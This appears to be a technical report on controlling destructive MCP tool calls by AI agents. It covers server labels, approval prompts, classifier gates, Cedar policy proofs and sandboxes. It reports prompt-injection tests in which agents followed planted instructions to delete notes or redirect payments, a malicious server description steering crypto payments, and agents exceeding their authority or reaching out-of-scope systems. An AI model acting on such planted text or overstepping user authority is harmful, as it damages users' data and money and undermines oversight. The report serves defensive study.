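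### Who owns the server and the host

A gate can rely on risk labels when one organisation runs both the server and the host. A company that writes its own accounting server can compare each label with the code, refuse to deploy a tool without all four annotations, and require a new review whenever a developer changes either the code or the label. MCP also lets servers attach custom metadata, so the company could label `send_payment` with the amount above which someone must approve a payment, and program its host to enforce that limit. The maintainers recommend custom metadata for this situation, although other companies' hosts wouldn't recognise the field.

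The company still has to expect honest mistakes, so it should back the most important labels with restricted passwords or other controls. Its safety comes from controlling the code at both ends, so it could get the same protection by keeping a table of tools in the host. But labels let each team classify the tools it writes, so nobody has to update a central list as the company adds more.

When the server and host have different owners, the host can't safely rely on reassuring labels, because a dishonest author could use one to get a destructive tool past the gate. If the host ignores these labels and follows the defaults, it has to treat every outside tool as potentially destructive, and the gate is no longer selective. Accepting every label wouldn't make the gate very selective either, because at least half of the tools outside Pipeworx would still count as destructive, mostly for lack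 of labels. The host needs its own evidence about what the tools do, or a control that works without that knowledge.

Some outside servers deserve more trust than others. Google gains little by mislabelling a tool on its own calendar server, because it could delete the user's events without the agent's help. A company might reasonably accept Google's labels for routine calendar work, while allowing for mistakes. It has less reason to trust the labels on a volunteer's payment server that holds the password to the company's bank account. If the gate relied on those labels, a false one could help the volunteer take money that they couldn't otherwise reach.

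## Asking a person before a destructive call

A host that can't rely on a server's labels can still ask the user. The user may know something that no label records, such as that Northgate Paper Ltd has already received its €1,840. In MCP, the host can prompt the user before it forwards a call, or the server can ask the user through elicitation after it receives the call.

With elicitation, the server sends the host a structured question, and the host shows it to the user and returns the answer. The server then acts or declines. The question can include facts that only the server has, such as how many records a deletion would remove. But elicitation works only if the host has declared support for it, and the server can't detect whether the host has already prompted the user.

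### When the question can't reach the user

A gate that can't carry out its check fails open if it lets the call through and fails closed if it blocks the call. Yao and colleagues describe a server in the official registry with a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool asks for confirmation through elicitation, but if the host doesn't support elicitation, the tool deletes the database without asking.

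Four popular hosts (Cline, LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel) neither relay such questions nor prompt before MCP tool calls by default. An agent running in any of them could delete the database without anyone being asked. A developer who tested the server only in a host that shows the question would not notice the problem.

MCP's specification doesn't state whether a server should proceed or refuse when it can't ask a person to confirm a destructive call. A server for Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, proceeds by default. A server for QGIS, a mapping program, leaves its own confirmation off by default because its developers expect hosts to check destructive calls. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, both servers would refuse.

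### Confirmation in 1,000 server repositories

To find out how common such gaps are, Yao and colleagues read the source code of 1,000 repositories from the official registry. They chose the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from about 17,000 others. They called a tool destructive if a call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Language models then sorted a sample of the tools into five tiers by what the server does before it acts.

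| Tier | What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Runs the call, with no confirmation and no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user, but runs the call if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

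Tools in the first two tiers have no confirmation on the server, and they make up an estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% interval 82% to 95%). The split between the two tiers is much less certain, since the interval for T0 alone runs from 43% to 88%.

A T2 tool typically rejects a call until the model repeats it with an argument such as `confirm` set to true. This may make a model reconsider, but it doesn't involve a person. In test runs where the user had asked for a deletion, one model set the argument on its first call in 135 of 160 cases, before the server had requested it.

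Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation. In 19 of them, a total of 168 tools ask the user before a destructive action by default. If the host can't relay the question, 30 of these tools proceed anyway, 100 accept a confirmation from the model, and 38 do not proceed. Most of the tools that ask can therefore run without an answer from a person.

An automatic list of destructive tools wouldn't ensure that a person is asked before every destructive call. The study's rule-based program missed 83% of the destructive tools in the repositories that the team examined in full, so a host that relied on its output to decide when to prompt would never prompt for those tools. None of the missed tools was in T3 or T4, so the servers wouldn't provide the missing check either.

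### Approval steps in 41 hosts

Yao and colleagues also traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in 41 popular open-source hosts, made up of 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build their own agents. They used an AI coding agent to follow each path through the source code. A second agent from a different company repeated the work for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result every time.

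The 32 hosts with no approval step by default are 16 of the applications and all 16 SDKs. Seven other applications, including the code editor VS Code and Google's Gemini CLI, prompt before ordinary calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the tool's labels to determine whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a language model. Marking a tool as destructive made no difference in the other 39 hosts, because seven prompt with or without the label and 32 don't prompt by default in either case.

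Twelve of the SDKs let developers add an approval step, either through a dedicated option or by running their own code before each call. Leaving this to the developer is reasonable, because an SDK's makers can't know whether the finished agent will have a user available to approve calls. But a developer who assumes that the SDK or the server already handles approval may build an agent that makes destructive calls without it.

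Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of the MCP applications they studied on GitHub. In this report's smaller sample of more popular applications, 9 of 25 (36%) have either an approval step or a model that decides whether to allow a call.

The team also tested how agents that don't ask a person to confirm deletions respond to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. A user asked the agent to list some notes and delete one of them, and the list contained a planted instruction to delete another. The test covered five low-cost models, four SDKs and three server set-ups, with 240 runs for each model. Four of the models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of their 960 combined runs, and the fifth never did.

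The results varied far more by model than by SDK. Among the four models that followed the planted instruction, the number of planted deletions ranged from 10 to 215 out of 240, while each SDK executed between 105 and 126. When the server only labelled the tool as destructive, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. When it required a `confirm` argument that the planted text didn't mention, 127 of 169 attempts still succeeded because the model supplied the argument. Stronger models may resist the attack better, but the `confirm` argument gave little protection once a model was following the planted instruction.

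### Combining servers and hosts

Whether a person sees a destructive call depends on both the host and the server, so Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 destructive tools from the sample with each host. They then checked whether the pair's default settings would require a person to decide. With the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs have no enforced approval. The host prompts the user in 31.9% of pairs, and the server does so in only 2.9%. Because servers rarely prompt the user, the unapproved share is close to the share of applications without an approval step (16 of 25, or 64%).

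The next table shows how the results for the applications would change under three other defaults. The last column covers tools that the rule-based program flagged but the coders judged not destructive.

| Default | Destructive pairs with no approval | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Non-destructive pairs where the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
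| Every host prompts unless the tool is labelled safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would change little, because most servers never send a question for the host to relay.

The third default would have a much larger effect. Each host would prompt for any tool that the tool's author hasn't labelled as read-only or non-destructive. The 5.4% still unapproved are destructive tools that carry one of those labels. This figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the tools that the program failed to flag. Including them raises the unapproved share to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

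The drawback is many more prompts about harmless actions, as the last column shows. In practice, harmless calls also greatly outnumber dangerous ones. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as Anthropic's data suggested, a host that prompts for all of those and a tenth of the others would show about 12 unnecessary prompts for every necessary one.

If every destructive tool failed closed, no pair would run without approval, but most would stop working. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the host would prompt and the user would approve, but the server would still refuse because it couldn't detect the approval. The study suggests letting a host declare that it obtains approval itself, so that a server would refuse only when nobody had asked the user.

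These percentages are shares of all possible pairs of tools and hosts. Each host has equal weight, so an obscure chat application counts as much as VS Code, and the percentages don't measure how many real calls go unapproved. They also describe default settings, which companies and users can change. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%, though the team had to rely on documentation for these. A pair counts as approved if a person has to decide, whether or not that person reads the question.

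### Whether people read the prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported an approval rate of 93% in March, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because even a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of prompts if only one in a hundred deserved a refusal.

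A better test of approval prompts is to show people something they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

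The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why five out of six testers missed the command early on. On this evidence, showing fewer prompts would help but wouldn't make people reliable. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting a replacement for the prompts.

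Yan found much better judgement in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the extra actions. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved, which may explain part of the difference. The session was also short, and some of the extra actions were welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of these participants allowed.

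Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions in this experiment. In a second group, a model let harmless actions through and showed participants ten prompts, including all seven for actions that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven actions. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were then asked about. After adjustment, this group's block rate for unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, so this comparison is less reliable than one from a fully randomised trial.

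Surveys suggest that people check risky requests more closely than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. If they do, a prompt about a deletion gets more scrutiny than the overall approval rate suggests.

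Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type, at 36%, was access to the internet, external APIs or connected tools, which includes most MCP calls. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions. Developers who knew of security incidents were less careful than the others, even after controlling for how much they used agents.

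The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as its frequency. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One example is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. An MCP prompt has the same weakness if it shows only a tool's name and arguments.

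In Wu's survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent has changed in a file, less often approved several of the riskiest kinds of action without close review. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution, but they do show that people don't approve everything automatically.

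Another option is to ask the user for limited permission. A user might let the agent edit files in one project folder, or send email only to colleagues, and see another prompt only when a call falls outside those limits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested such a system with 16 people, 13 of whom admitted to clicking "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with the new system, and 15 of the 16 preferred it. The sample is very small, but the approach suits selective gating because routine calls continue without interruption and the user is still asked about new kinds of action.

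### Classifiers that replace the prompt

Some hosts now have a language model decide instead of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project run without review, and almost everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside tools. Anthropic describes two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no to whether it should block the action, and leans towards blocking.
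2. If the filter answers yes, the model reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous action. The software also removes the results of earlier calls, which might contain planted instructions.

In the March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its authority. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

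In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This is a good reason to ask the user, who knows what the request meant.

The main argument for a classifier is that it catches more dangerous commands than people do at the level of attention they actually give. In the study of 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Adding the prompt back would give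 little extra safety to users who click through their prompts.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

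The company then commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them and the test is weak evidence about the classifier. There is clearer evidence from OpenAI's Codex that automatic review can help. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with its automatic reviewer, although OpenAI has since released a new version.

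There is less independent evidence. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope wasn't. According to Yan's summary, automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, responded to the August results by asking for more independent confirmation.

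Because a classifier evaluates each call as it happens, new tools don't create a backlog. But it has no access to the code on someone else's server, so it would probably allow a call to the mislabelled `tidy_records` tool, as would most users. A classifier also protects only the hosts that have one, and of the 41 open-source hosts, only Qwen Code did.

A classifier could let routine calls through, block those that are never acceptable, and send a few high-stakes ones to a person. The risk is that the person may still approve actions that exceed the task. In Yan's second group, the model picked out every such action, and participants still approved 46% of them. Auto mode relies less on the user. It blocks a flagged action and tells the agent to find a safer way, returning to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that users review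 high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

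## Policy checks at run time, and what can be proved about them

A runtime gate that follows written rules makes the same decision on the same request every time, while a language model that reviews tool calls may allow a call one day and block it the next. Software can also prove facts about the gate's rules before any agent runs, whereas nobody can prove in advance what the language model will do. These proofs help only with calls that reach the gate.

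### The reference monitor

The US Air Force had a similar problem in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended controlling what each program could reach, whatever its author intended. Whenever a program tried to use a file, a device or another program, a *reference monitor* would compare the attempt with a list of what that user was allowed to do. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

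1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If a program can alter the monitor, the monitor's decisions can't be trusted. Any program that the system exempts from the monitor becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. If the monitor is too big to analyse, nobody can know whether it works.

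Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, which acted for the user with the memory check switched off. The Air Force therefore had to trust the whole operating system, about 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was far too much to verify. An MCP server that holds the password to a company's bank account is in much the same position. A gate can check the agent's request, but the server then acts for the agent with its own code and access.

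### What a gateway, a policy engine and a sandbox can check

Gateways, policy engines and sandboxes all try to do the reference monitor's job for agents, but they check different things.

| Gate | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway on the network path | The tool name, arguments and user's identity for each call that passes through it | The conversation, tools on the user's own machine, and what the server does with the call |
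| Policy engine in the host | Every call the host forwards, plus the conversation and earlier calls | Actions that involve no tool call, and what the server does with the call |
| Sandbox around a server | The files the server opens and the network addresses it contacts | The meaning of what it sends, such as whether a payment is for €5 or €500,000 |

None of them meets all three of Anderson's requirements easily. A gateway runs separately from the agent, so the agent can't easily tamper with it. But it checks every call only if the agent has no other route to the tools. About half of the servers in the official registry run on the user's machine, and calls to them never cross the network. In tests in 2026, agents reached systems outside their authorised scope, so a company shouldn't assume that its agent will use only the route through the gateway.

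A policy engine in the host also receives local calls, but an agent that can edit the host's settings may be able to turn the engine off. A sandbox restricts whatever the server's code does, documented or not, but it relies on the operating system's kernel, which is now far larger than the system Anderson considered too big to verify.

### One payment through a policy engine

Suppose a company lets its agent pay approved suppliers up to €500 at a time. Here is such a rule for the `send_payment` tool in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business:

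```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"send_payment",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.amount_eur <= 500 &&
  ["Northgate Paper Ltd", "Hale Print"].contains(context.input.payee)
};
```

The agent now tries to pay Northgate's €1,840 invoice:

1. The host sends the call to the gateway with a signed token that identifies the user.
2. The gateway passes the tool name, the arguments and the facts in the token to the policy engine.
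3. The engine looks for a `permit` rule that the call satisfies. Northgate is an approved payee, but the amount is over €500, so no rule matches.
4. The engine denies the call by default, and the payment server never receives it.

If the invoice were for €340, the rule would match. The engine would then look for `forbid` rules, any one of which overrides every `permit`. If it found none, the gateway would forward the call.

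The token is more trustworthy than the arguments. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the model can't change a fact in the signed token, such as a customer's membership tier, but writes the arguments itself. The rule restricts those arguments to permitted values but can't check whether the model picked the right one, so the agent could still pay Hale Print the €340 owed to Northgate.

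### Proving that no permitted payment exceeds €500

A tester could try a few hundred payments and confirm that the engine refuses the large ones. An automated solver can cover every possible payment at once. Let *a* be the amount, *p* the payee and *S* the set of approved payees. The rule permits a payment when *a* ≤ 500 and *p* is in *S*. To prove that no permitted payment exceeds €500, the solver looks for a payment that breaks the claim, which would have to satisfy

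*a* ≤ 500 and *p* ∈ *S* and *a* > 500

No number is both at most 500 and greater than 500, so no such payment exists and the claim holds for every amount and payee.

Anyone can see this for a single rule, but a company may have dozens of rules that interact. With permit rules *P*<sub>1</sub> to *P*<sub>m</sub> and forbid rules *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>n</sub>, the engine allows a request when

(*P*<sub>1</sub> or … or *P*<sub>m</sub>) and not (*F*<sub>1</sub> or … or *F*<sub>n</sub>)

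The solver looks for a request that satisfies this formula and has *a* > 500. If a colleague adds a rule that lets finance managers pay Northgate any amount, the solver finds a counterexample, such as a finance manager paying Northgate €501. The company can then narrow the new rule or forbid all `send_payment` calls above €500. The forbid rule keeps the claim true for that tool whatever permit rules people add later.

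The solver checks only the claim it is given. The rule above also permits a payment of −€2,000, because the tool's schema accepts any whole number and −2,000 is less than 500. The solver can find this problem only if someone thinks to ask about negative amounts.

Cedar's designers left out loops and stored state partly so that a program could translate any valid policy into a formula like these. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes five analyses that AWS runs on Cedar policies. Two test whether a set of policies allows everything or denies everything. The other three compare two sets, testing whether they are equivalent, whether they have no permitted requests in common, and whether one allows everything the other does. To check the €500 limit with the last of these, the company writes a reference policy that allows every payment up to €500 and nothing else, then checks that it allows every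 payment the live policies allow.

The solver is fast enough for daily use. On eight example applications, the median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight, including rules that had no effect because other rules already covered the same requests.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

AWS sells a gateway that works this way. Its policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every tool call that no rule permits. If the rules would always deny a tool, the gateway also removes it from the list the agent receives, so the model doesn't try to call it.

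Administrators can write rules in Cedar or describe them in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. The software compares the translated rule with a schema generated from the MCP tool descriptions to catch references to tools or arguments that don't exist. A solver then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or can never apply. In one of AWS's examples, someone meant to permit refunds for gold or platinum customers but wrote "and" instead of "or", so the rule required customers to be both.

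When the administrator attaches the rules to the gateway, the solver also checks how they interact and rejects the set if it finds a conflict. AWS offers an open-source tool that compares old and new versions of a policy. For example, suppose an online shop bars bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and somebody adds the condition "and the quantity is over 200". The added condition loosens the rule, even though it makes the rule look stricter. The shop now gives a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule would have barred.

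These checks are good at finding rules that make no sense, but they can miss rules that are coherent and still wrong. If the finance director asks for a limit of €500 and the model writes 5,000, the rule would pass because it contradicts nothing and permits only some payments. AWS reports that the checks significantly improve the accuracy of generated policies, but it gives no figures. A careful company would state its most important limits separately and have the solver check the rules against them, or have someone read the rules.

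### AgentBound's sandbox

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sandbox for MCP servers that run on the user's own machine. Each server comes with a manifest, a list of the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The idea comes from Android, where apps declare their permissions. The software runs each server in a container, an isolated environment. The server starts with no access to anything outside the container, and the software grants only the access the manifest lists. The user fills in details, such as which folder the server may read.

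The sandbox works even when a server's description is false. One malicious server in the tests is described as looking up places on Google Maps, but its code sends the request to a different address. Neither the tool's name nor its arguments reveal this, so a gateway that checks the call would let it through. The sandbox lets the server contact only Google's address, so the connection to the other address fails.

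To avoid writing manifests by hand, the team had a language model read each server's source code and draft five versions, which a second model merged. They did this for 296 popular servers and evaluated the results in two ways.

The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers. Most didn't reply. Of those who did, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% therefore comes from only 21 verdicts.

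Two of the researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers themselves, deciding whether each server needed each of 17 capabilities. The model agreed with them on 787 of the 816 decisions (96.4%), but many of those were easy, because few servers need a camera or a microphone. By a stricter measure, the model's whole manifest matched theirs for 28 of the 48 servers (58%). However, 23 of the model's 29 errors left out a capability that the server needed, which may stop the server working but doesn't give it any extra access.

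The team tested the sandbox on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The sandbox stopped eight of the attacks and part of a ninth. The other five stayed within what the manifest allowed or manipulated only the model. In one, the description of a server for telling the time contains instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments it makes through another server. The sandbox does not block these payments because they still go through a permitted service.

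The sandbox added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Linux machine, and servers took up to about 0.4 seconds longer to start. A language model usually takes far longer than these delays to choose its next call, so speed is no reason to omit the sandbox.

The container downloads and installs the server before it restricts the network, so any code that runs during installation can contact any address. The protection also depends on Docker, the container software, and on the Linux kernel. A user can't put a container around a server that runs on somebody else's computer.

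### Rules that check arguments

*Progent* (2025) describes a policy engine that checks the arguments of each tool call as well as the tool's name. In tests with prompt injection, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many of their tasks as before. A simpler defence that filtered tools by name let more attacks succeed, and the agents completed fewer tasks. Such a filter has to allow every use of a tool that the task needs, including an attacker's.

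*NOMOS* (2026) compiles an organisation's written policies into rules for tool calls and verifies the rules before the agent runs. The evaluation used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Without a gate, attacks on the banking tasks succeeded 46.5% of the time against a Gemma model and 44.1% against a Llama model. With the gate, none succeeded by the benchmark's measure.

AgentDojo can count an attack as successful when the agent attempts the harmful call, even if the gate refuses it. On tasks in the chat app Slack, it reported a 10.5% attack success rate against the gated Llama agent, although none of the malicious calls ran. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found the same problem with its own gate, which denied the attacker's calls in every Slack run that the benchmark counted as a successful attack. When only calls that ran are counted, attacks got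 past *NOMOS* once with Gemma and twice with Llama, all on the travel tasks.

Some attacks don't need a tool call, so a gate on tool calls has nothing to check. In one of AgentDojo's travel tasks, for example, the attacker only wants the agent to recommend a particular business in its final answer.

### Who writes the policies

Systems differ in who writes the rules. AWS expects a company's security, compliance and operations teams to write them, which they can do without changing the agent's code. Bühler and colleagues want each server's developers to publish a manifest with the server, so that everyone who installs it can use the same one.

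A manifest covers a whole server and uses a fixed set of capabilities, so the work of writing manifests grows with the number of servers, not the number of tools. The two researchers each spent eight hours writing 24 manifests, or 20 minutes per manifest. At that rate, the 19,388 servers in Stein's count would take about 6,500 hours, nearly four years of work for one person. Generating two sets of 296 manifests with language models cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest. At that price, manifests for all of Stein's servers would cost roughly $3,250. Manifests can therefore keep up with the growth in servers if people trust the models' drafts, or if developers check the manifests for their own servers.

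A model can't find limits on arguments in the server's code, however, because only the company knows which suppliers it has approved and how much an agent may pay them. At the average rates in Stein's data, a company with five servers has about 16 action tools that need rules, and each new server adds about three more. One team can manage that many, and the solver can easily check the rules. Even for 100 rules, comparing all 4,950 pairs would take about five minutes at 60 milliseconds per query.

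Developers of a general assistant can't write such rules in advance, so one option is to have a language model write new rules for each request. *Progent* can do this, and in a separate test its generated rules cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. According to *Progent*, even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

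*Progent* can also change its rules during a task as the agent learns more. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the model that updates the rules reads the results of earlier calls, which may contain planted instructions. *Progent* uses one prompt to decide whether an update is needed and another to write it, so an attack has to succeed against both. But the defence depends on a language model ignoring the planted instructions. The engine would apply the resulting rules exactly, even if an attacker had influenced them.

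### The policy, the code and the world

A company that calls its payment agent "provably safe" could mean any of three things:

- **The policy has a property.** The rules permit no payment above €500.
- **The enforcement code applies the policy.** The gateway checks every call, gets the answer that the rules imply, and acts on it.
- **The world stays safe.** The company doesn't suffer the loss that the rules are meant to prevent.

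The solver proves the claim about the policy. This claim is the easiest of the three to prove because the policy is a short text with an exact meaning.

The claim about the code is harder to prove. Cedar's developers wrote a model of the policy engine in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them, and proved that the model follows Cedar's rules. Customers use a separate version written in the programming language Rust. The developers haven't proved that version correct, but they run both on many random requests and compare the answers. They test the Rust version of the analysis tools against its Lean model the same way every day. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* claims that the analysis exactly matches how policies behave in production. That is a little too strong, because random tests make a mismatch unlikely but can't rule it out.

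Torlak reports that the proofs for the analysis tools alone took 505 hours and run to about 22,000 lines, for 2,200 lines of code. Writing the proofs exposed subtle bugs, but they assume that the solver is correct. They also do not cover the rest of the gateway, such as the code that reads the user's token and the network settings that should force every call through the gateway.

The claim about the world also depends on what the tool does. Let *L* be the money the company loses through one call. The policy guarantees that the amount in the call, *a*, is at most €500. To conclude that *L* is at most €500, we also need *L* ≤ *a*, which can be false even when the proof about the policy is correct. It is false if the payment server adds a €2 fee, or if it repeats a payment after a dropped connection, in which case the company could lose €1,000. If the server treats `amount_eur` as thousands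 of euros, the loss could be €500,000.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, the statement that *L* ≤ *a* is a very small world model. Someone has to supply one for every high-stakes tool the policy permits and update it when the tool changes. The server's own description is a weak basis for it because descriptions often don't match the code.

The tests of *NOMOS* show that things can go wrong even when agents follow the enforced rules. On the banking tasks, planted instructions diverted payments to the wrong people, which the rules allowed because those people were known payees. In one travel task, the Llama agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, which the written policy didn't forbid. In another, both models created a calendar event for the attacker because the compiled rule was weaker than the sentence it came from. A proof about the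 compiled rule would not detect that error, since it takes the rule as given.

The gate in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* had a similar gap. One of its policies tracked where the data in each call came from, but it didn't check whether a hotel met the user's requirements for price or rating. A few attacks persuaded the agent to book the wrong hotel. Someone could add a rule about price, but the user might also care about location or cancellation terms, which would need rules too.

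### Which policies a monitor can enforce

There are also policies that no gate of this kind can enforce, however well people write the rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor can observe what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which state that a particular bad thing never happens.

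In this technical sense, a policy is a safety property if we can judge each run of the program on its own and every violation becomes final at some step. More precisely, for any run that violates the policy, there is a number *i* such that every continuation of its first *i* steps also violates it. The monitor can stop the program just before that step.

| Policy | Can a monitor enforce it? | Why |
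|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays more than €500 at once | Yes | The call itself shows the violation |
| The agent never sends a message after reading a confidential file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the agent has read one |
| The agent's messages reveal nothing about a patient's record | No | This depends on what the agent would have written if the record had been different |
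| The agent eventually pays every refund it owes | No | However late the refund is, the agent could still pay it |

A monitor can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy than the one we want. If the agent can't send any message after it reads the patient's record, it can't leak the record in a message, but it also can't send the patient an appointment reminder. Default deny has the same trade-off.

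The rule about confidential files depends on what the agent has already read, but Cedar doesn't keep a record between calls. Other software has to record that the agent has read a confidential file and pass that fact to the engine with each later request. The rule also has to define sending a message. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send one, some of them well hidden, and that the definition has to include them all. For an agent, these include email, chat, calendar invitations and web requests, and the next server it connects to may add another. New tools can therefore weaken the rule even if its text stays the same, unless the gate treats every unfamiliar tool as a possible way to send a message.

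A monitor can't enforce even some safety properties, because it must be able to stop the violation. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can't enforce this rule because time keeps passing even if it halts the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, adds this limit to the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a gate can prevent an agent from paying an invoice twice, but it can only observe that the invoice's due date has passed.

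### Trust beyond the gateway

Michael Schwartz, head of the software company Gluu, objects to relying on a gateway at all. In a talk at the 2026 MCP Dev Summit, reported in Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he argued that a check at the gateway implies trust in all the traffic beyond it. That conflicts with zero trust, the security principle that a request shouldn't be trusted merely because it comes from inside the network. For example, a script on the company's own network might bypass the gateway and call the payment service directly. The service might accept the call because it relies on the gateway to check requests.

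Schwartz proposes giving each service its own policy engine. The payment service would apply the €500 limit to every request, whether it came through the gateway, from a script or from another company's agent. This is technically feasible because Cedar's engine is small enough to add to any application, according to The Stack, a technology news site. It also fits Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, because every request to the service goes through the check.

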